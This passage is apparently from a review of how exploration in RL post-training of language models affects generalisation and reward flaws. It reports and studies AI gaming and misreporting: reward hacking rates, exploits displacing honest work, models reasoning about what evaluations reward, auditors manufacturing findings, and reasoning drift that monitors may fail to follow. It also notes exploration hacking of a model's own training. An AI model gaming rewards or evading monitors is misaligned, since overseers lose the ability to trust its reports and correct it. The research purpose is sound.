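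| Study | Change in training | Test | New domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Incomplete problems, reward for abstaining, schedule | Database queries and tool calls | Yes, in the kind of request |
| Zhan and colleagues | Reward for new tactics | Another set of support conversations | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Rewards for varied wording and for quality | Dialogues from the same graded collection | No |
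| Zhao and colleagues | Search over a population of policies | The same booking domains | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Prediction of later rewards | New scenarios in the same games | No |

The only study that tested on a new domain changed the tasks and rewards but not the sampling method. The studies that made the model's actions more varied show benefits only within the training domain.

### Feature coverage

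A theoretical result from January 2026 helps to explain when varied responses could matter for new prompts. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe each response y to a prompt x by a list of numerical features, φ(x, y), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. Training can learn a feature's weight only if the possible responses to a prompt differ in that feature.

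Let V be the covariance matrix of the features among the policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over n training prompts. The feature-coverage condition requires that every response to every prompt, including new ones, satisfies

φ(x, y) = V · b + r

for some vector b, with a remainder r that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In other words, a new response may differ from the training responses only in ways that already varied during training, apart from a small remainder. Under this condition, the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Four times as many prompts halve the bound.

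Suppose one feature records whether a reply asks for a missing detail. If every training request is complete, this feature is zero for all responses, so V contains no variation in that direction. On a vague request, the whole feature is then in the remainder, no matter how many complete requests the company collects. Meeting the condition requires vague requests in the training data.

Once the data include them, the variety of responses matters too. Whether the policy asks a question is a feature with a variance of 0.25 if it asks half the time, but only 0.0099 if it asks 1% of the time. The condition can hold in both cases, but the main term of the bound grows as the smallest non-zero variance falls. If asking is the feature that varies least and nothing else changes, the main term is about 25 times as large for the policy that rarely asks, so it would need about 640 times as many prompts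 to make up the difference.

The theorem doesn't guarantee success in a new domain, because its bound applies to the average over prompts from the same source as the training prompts. It also assumes that training uses the true rewards, with no reward-model errors, and averages exactly over all possible responses, whereas real training uses only a sample of them. Li and colleagues checked the theory only in simulations with a few dozen features.

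### When a new user holds different values

New users can also differ in what they want the assistant to prioritise. Since Kirk and colleagues, several other groups, including West and Potts (2025), have found that post-training makes outputs less varied. This need not be a problem if the model can still change its behaviour on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) tested whether it can.

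The researchers used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individual choice or loyalty to the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side and kept all questions about work and family out of the training data. With SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all test questions when the prompt expressed no preference, which the researchers call default collapse. The effect was about as strong on work and family as on the topics used in training.

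The models also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. This loss of steerability appeared under SFT, RLHF and DPO, and it too carried over to the topics of work and family. It grew with longer training and, in the RLHF and DPO runs, with a weaker KL penalty. The loss came later when the models wrote answers in their own words, and some could still argue for a view they no longer selected from a list.

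Too little exploration can't explain the result for RLHF. Since each question had only two answers, Dierking and colleagues calculated the average reward exactly instead of sampling responses. The training fully accounted for both answers and still made the model less able to give one of them, because the reward always favoured the other.

In most failures, the models had lost recognition, meaning they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Only a small share were outright refusals to follow the instruction. The researchers then briefly trained the Llama models to match answers to views, without asking them to adopt either view. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to more than 90% on test questions, while the models largely kept their default. The recognition prompts resemble the steering prompts, which may explain some of the recovery. Even so, training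 on a new kind of task restored steerability without wider sampling.

A second remedy sets a target for how often each view should appear when the user states no preference. If p(s) is the share of view s under ordinary RLHF and q(s) is its target share, the best policy under a penalty for missing the target gives it a share proportional to

p(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w

where w, between 0 and 1, rises with the strength of the penalty. If RLHF would express one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split, a w of 0.5 gives shares of about 91% and 9%, and a w of 0.8 gives about 71% and 29%. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different responses stay as they were under RLHF. In two preliminary experiments, training of this kind moved the model's views on one value closer to their target while still raising the reward on another.

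These experiments tested steerability with prompts that name the view to adopt. In a longer conversation, a user's values may emerge only gradually, and the assistant has to infer them before acting on them. Dierking and colleagues leave that case to future work.

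## Wider sampling when the reward is flawed

When the reward is flawed, some responses score well without doing the task, such as code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. A policy that tries more responses will find more of these responses as well as more real solutions. Some recent models hack rewards far more often than others. The testing company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of trials for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

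### How often training meets a flaw

Suppose a training step samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, for a total of 8,192, and one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward. Each step then produces about eight exploits. Even an exploit with a probability of one in a million per response has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 200 such steps, the length of Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run.

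The eight exploits will usually fall in different groups, and GRPO reinforces each one unless every other response in its group also earns full reward. If the other 15 responses all fail, the exploit gets an advantage of +3.87. If half the group earns full reward, it gets +1.00. GRPO therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on problems the policy can't yet solve, where wider sampling should also help most.

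A reliable exploit can displace honest work. If the exploit always earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the exploit has the higher average reward, and in the model that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse, the probability of the honest behaviour eventually falls to zero. If the honest method also succeeds every time, the average rewards are equal, and training favours whichever behaviour was more likely at the start. A model that is already competent at the task is therefore less likely to end up relying on the exploit than one that still has to learn the task.

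The number of exploits depends on the total number of responses and the policy's probabilities, so dividing the same budget differently among similar prompts changes little. Novelty bonuses change the probabilities, and can make rare exploits more common along with rare solutions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues from theory that developers should pay attention to what a model tries as well as how much it explores, because exploration determines which behaviours are rewarded or penalised. A capable model could also influence its own training by choosing what to try, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies.

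### When a model supplies the reward

In RLHF, the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, often between responses from the starting policy, and its scores are most reliable for similar responses. As training moves the policy away from these, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality levels off and then falls. Gao and colleagues (2023) measured this effect, called reward-model over-optimisation, by using a second, stronger reward model as the standard of quality. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes typical results, such as a policy that repeats pleasing but irrelevant words, or one that maximises a safety score by never answering.

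Errors in the reward have an exponential effect on the policy. Under a KL penalty of weight β, overrating a response by e multiplies its probability relative to that of a correctly rated response by exp(e/β). If β is 0.1, an error of 0.05 multiplies this ratio by 1.6, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by 148.

A reward model is more likely to make large errors on unfamiliar topics. Suppose people labelled only conversations about billing, where confident and complete answers were usually best. A reward model trained on their choices may also score a confident answer about a lease higher, when the right reply is to ask which country the tenant lives in. If training then includes questions about leases, the policy learns the reward model's mistake.

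Kirk and colleagues' reward model agreed with human choices almost as often on news summaries as on summaries of the kind it was trained on. But that agreement is an average over ordinary pairs of responses, and training pushes the language model towards the responses that the reward model overrates most, so a fixed test set can understate the effect of the reward model's errors.

### Optimism and pessimism

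UCB and XPO optimistically favour uncertain options, but this gathers information only if somebody checks those options. If nobody does, the policy keeps whatever the reward model overrates.

Suppose a policy gives two replies equally often. The reward model scores reply A at 0.70, give or take 0.05, and reply B at 0.75, give or take 0.30. A's true value is 0.70. The table shows the best policy at a KL weight of 0.1 under three ways of treating the uncertainty.

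| Score used in training | Share of B | True average reward if B is worth 0.50 | If B is worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus uncertainty | 95% | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Estimate alone | 62% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Estimate minus uncertainty | 12% | 0.68 | 0.73 |

If B is worth 0.50, the starting policy earned 0.60, so training with either optimism or the plain estimate makes the policy worse. If people were labelling new samples, the optimistic policy would give them many examples of B to judge, and the next reward model would correct the score. Without new labels, the mistake stays. Pessimism protects against it, but if B is worth 0.95, the starting policy earned about 0.83, so training with pessimism makes the policy worse.

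#### Why offline training calls for caution

Xiong and colleagues turn this into theorems for a reward that is a weighted sum of features φ(x, y). They measure how uncertain the reward of a response is by

Γ(x, y) = √( (φ(x, y) − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x, y) − ν) )

where ν is a reference point, such as the average features of the starting policy's responses. The matrix Σ adds up the differences in features between the two responses in each labelled pair. Γ is large when a response differs from the reference in ways that people have rarely compared. The formula resembles the novelty score of Tuyls and colleagues, but it counts only comparisons that somebody has labelled.

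Let r be the true reward, r̂ the estimate, π̂ the policy trained on the estimate and π any policy we would like to match. The shortfall of π̂, with the KL penalty included in both policies' scores, is

average of (r − r̂) under π + average of (r̂ − r) under π̂ − β · KL(π ‖ π̂)

The first term is how much r̂ underestimates the reward for π's responses, and the second is how much it overestimates the reward for π̂'s responses. The second term is the problem, because training selects responses with a high r̂ and therefore favours those whose reward is overestimated.

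A pessimistic trainer subtracts c · Γ from the estimate, with c large enough that the result is very probably below the true reward everywhere. The second term then can't be positive. The first term is at most 2c times the average Γ of the responses that π writes, because the original estimate may be too low by c · Γ and the trainer subtracts another c · Γ. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the labels cover well, but the bound is loose for policies that write responses nobody has compared.

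#### Why online training gains from exploration

In the online version, people label new pairs of responses in every round. Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy exploits by maximising the current reward estimate under the KL penalty. The second explores by choosing responses whose reward relative to the main policy's is most uncertain, but it departs from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies. People compare one response from each policy, and the trainer then refits the reward model. Users receive only a version of the main policy, so a poor response from the second policy uses up one label but does no other harm.

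The number of labels this procedure needs to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as d²/ε², where d is the number of features, so halving ε takes about four times as many labels. Unlike the offline guarantee, this bound doesn't require the original dataset to cover good responses.

If the original data are varied enough, the theory allows a simpler scheme in which the starting policy supplies the second response. New labels still help in this scheme because the main policy produces responses closer to the best ones as it improves. Xiong and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2, which began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added 1.4 million new ones.

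If training counts as online only when people provide new judgements, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, even though the policy writes new responses at every step. Adding an optimistic bonus to such a run pushes the policy towards the reward model's errors, with no new judgements to correct them.

The theory is hard to apply exactly because nobody has a reliable formula for Γ in a large neural network. One substitute is to train five reward models and subtract the variance of their scores from the average. Suppose four models score a response at 0.9 and the fifth scores it at 0.1. The average is 0.74 and the variance is 0.10, so with a weight of 1 the response gets 0.64 and ranks below one that all five score at 0.70. This method reduces over-optimisation, but it can't detect an error that all five models share, which is a danger when they learn from the same labels.

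In practice, developers have also approximated exploration by comparing responses from different checkpoints, different temperatures, or a policy and its best-of-n version. Picking the best of 16 responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 1.84, whereas PPO runs at Anthropic in 2022 moved it by more than 25. Best-of-n therefore stays much closer to responses that the reward model can score accurately.

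### Which traits become more common

Training can also spread traits that the reward does not specify. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to help developers identify and remove the causes of misaligned traits, and to settle by measurement questions that researchers have mostly debated qualitatively. The team tested it across different training pipelines and models.

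A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), asks a related question using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When each response either has a trait or doesn't, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's frequency = Cov( π_new / π_old, s )

where s is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest. The covariance is taken over the old policy's responses. If 10% of responses flatter the user and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, flattery rises to 12%, and the covariance is 0.02.

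In simulations of GRPO, the reward depended on a hidden quality of each response, which was correlated with the trait. The equation tracked the trait's frequency very closely. A trait that no response showed could not become more common, however strongly it was associated with reward.

Wider sampling can therefore add a harmful trait to the responses that training selects from, but it can also weaken an accidental correlation. If all the good responses in a sample happen to flatter the user, training makes flattery more common. This effect is weaker if the sample also includes good responses without flattery. Similarly, wider exploration of the cross-shaped world stopped background colour from being a useful cue.

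Training on more varied tasks risks encouraging reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what will score well instead of about the task. Redwood Research describes training as selection among patterns of reasoning, in which a pattern spreads if it causes behaviour that leads training to select it, and its starting probability also matters. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model based on this idea to study reward-seeking. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, and enough extra diversity lets it do so even if it starts out rarer.

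Cheng and colleagues' theorem, in which the most widely valid strategies survive, suggests why. A method for geometry works only on geometry, but working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task. This is consistent with the evidence that varied tasks help transfer, because variety favours general strategies, but a flawed reward can make a bad general strategy one of the highest-scoring.

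OpenAI reports that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, one of its models reasoned at length in some scenarios about whether it was being evaluated and what the evaluation rewarded. A model can also guess wrong about what is rewarded. For instance, it might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards following them.

### Reasoning that the reward doesn't check

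RLVR usually scores only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can change freely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how far the language of this reasoning can move from ordinary human language. They define drift as the KL divergence from the human distribution of reasoning and answers to the model's, averaged over prompts. They prove that reward training sets no upper limit on drift, because the policy can change its reasoning in any way that leaves the answers as good as before. Imitation does set a limit, because the model trains on examples of the reasoning it should produce.

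They tested this on grade-school mathematics with three small models and five random seeds per training method. To measure legibility, they cut the reasoning off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. A negative number in the last column means the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, when the two versions had similar accuracy.

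| Model | Accuracy before training | Best after reward training | Best after imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems but kept writing after it had given the right answer, so about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and they were the only models whose language drifted. Copies of these two models trained with different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation were, so each run had drifted in a different direction. A monitor trained on the same tasks may therefore fail to follow the reasoning of the model it monitors.

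Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from discovering new behaviour, which is also the purpose of exploration. But they studied only three models and one dataset, so the result could reflect some other difference between Qwen and the other two models. The language of the models they studied also stayed far more readable than the worst examples from leading models.

A third theorem says that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. But drift here includes every departure from human behaviour, even making fewer mistakes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model whose reasoning for each answer matches theirs, but which is right 99% of the time, has a drift of 0.14. At 99.99%, its drift is 0.60. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that accurate reasoning has to become unreadable. There is some practical evidence that readability and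 performance conflict, since DeepSeek's R1 team found that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

A model's reasoning can also stop matching its answer while staying readable. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) examined a model that reasons about which object an image question refers to and then draws a box around it. Training rewarded only the position of the box. After 500 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.4 points, but the share of 10,000 test samples in which the model drew a correct box and named the wrong kind of object had also risen, from 4.01% to 4.98%.

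### Better checks, fresh labels and KL penalties

The most direct remedy is a reward that is harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for reaching the right answer on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor hacked both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With half of each batch used to correct this, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

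Penalising the exploits that a monitor detects is riskier. Suppose an obvious exploit appears once in 1,000 responses and a subtle one once in 10,000, and the monitor catches only the obvious one. A step of 8,192 responses still contains the subtle exploit about 0.8 times on average, and the obvious one no longer competes with it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Wider sampling would speed this up by finding the subtle exploit sooner.

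Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose GRAFT, a method that confines what the model learns from exploits detected by a monitor to a separate set of parameters, instead of penalizing the exploits. The developers remove these parameters after training. In their experiments, this removal could also prevent exploits that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

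Fresh labels correct a reward model on the kinds of responses the policy now produces, and in the theory of Xiong and colleagues they make exploration worthwhile. They help less if the labellers can't recognise the exploit either. RLVR usually has no reward model to refit, but people can instead read unusual high-scoring responses and repair the checker.

A KL penalty limits how often the trained model produces an exploit. Suppose an exploit scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the starting model produces the exploit once in 1,000 responses. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty then produces it 96% of the time at a KL weight of 0.1, 13% at 0.2 and 0.7% at 0.5. The same figures apply to a correct solution that is equally rare and scores the same, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit would also suppress the solution.

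Training on good behaviour may change which behaviours a model tries. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking. These results show that good behaviour can carry over to new domains, but they are weak evidence about exploration because the training changed both the tasks and the rewards.

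Developers can also watch for exploits as they spread. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run.
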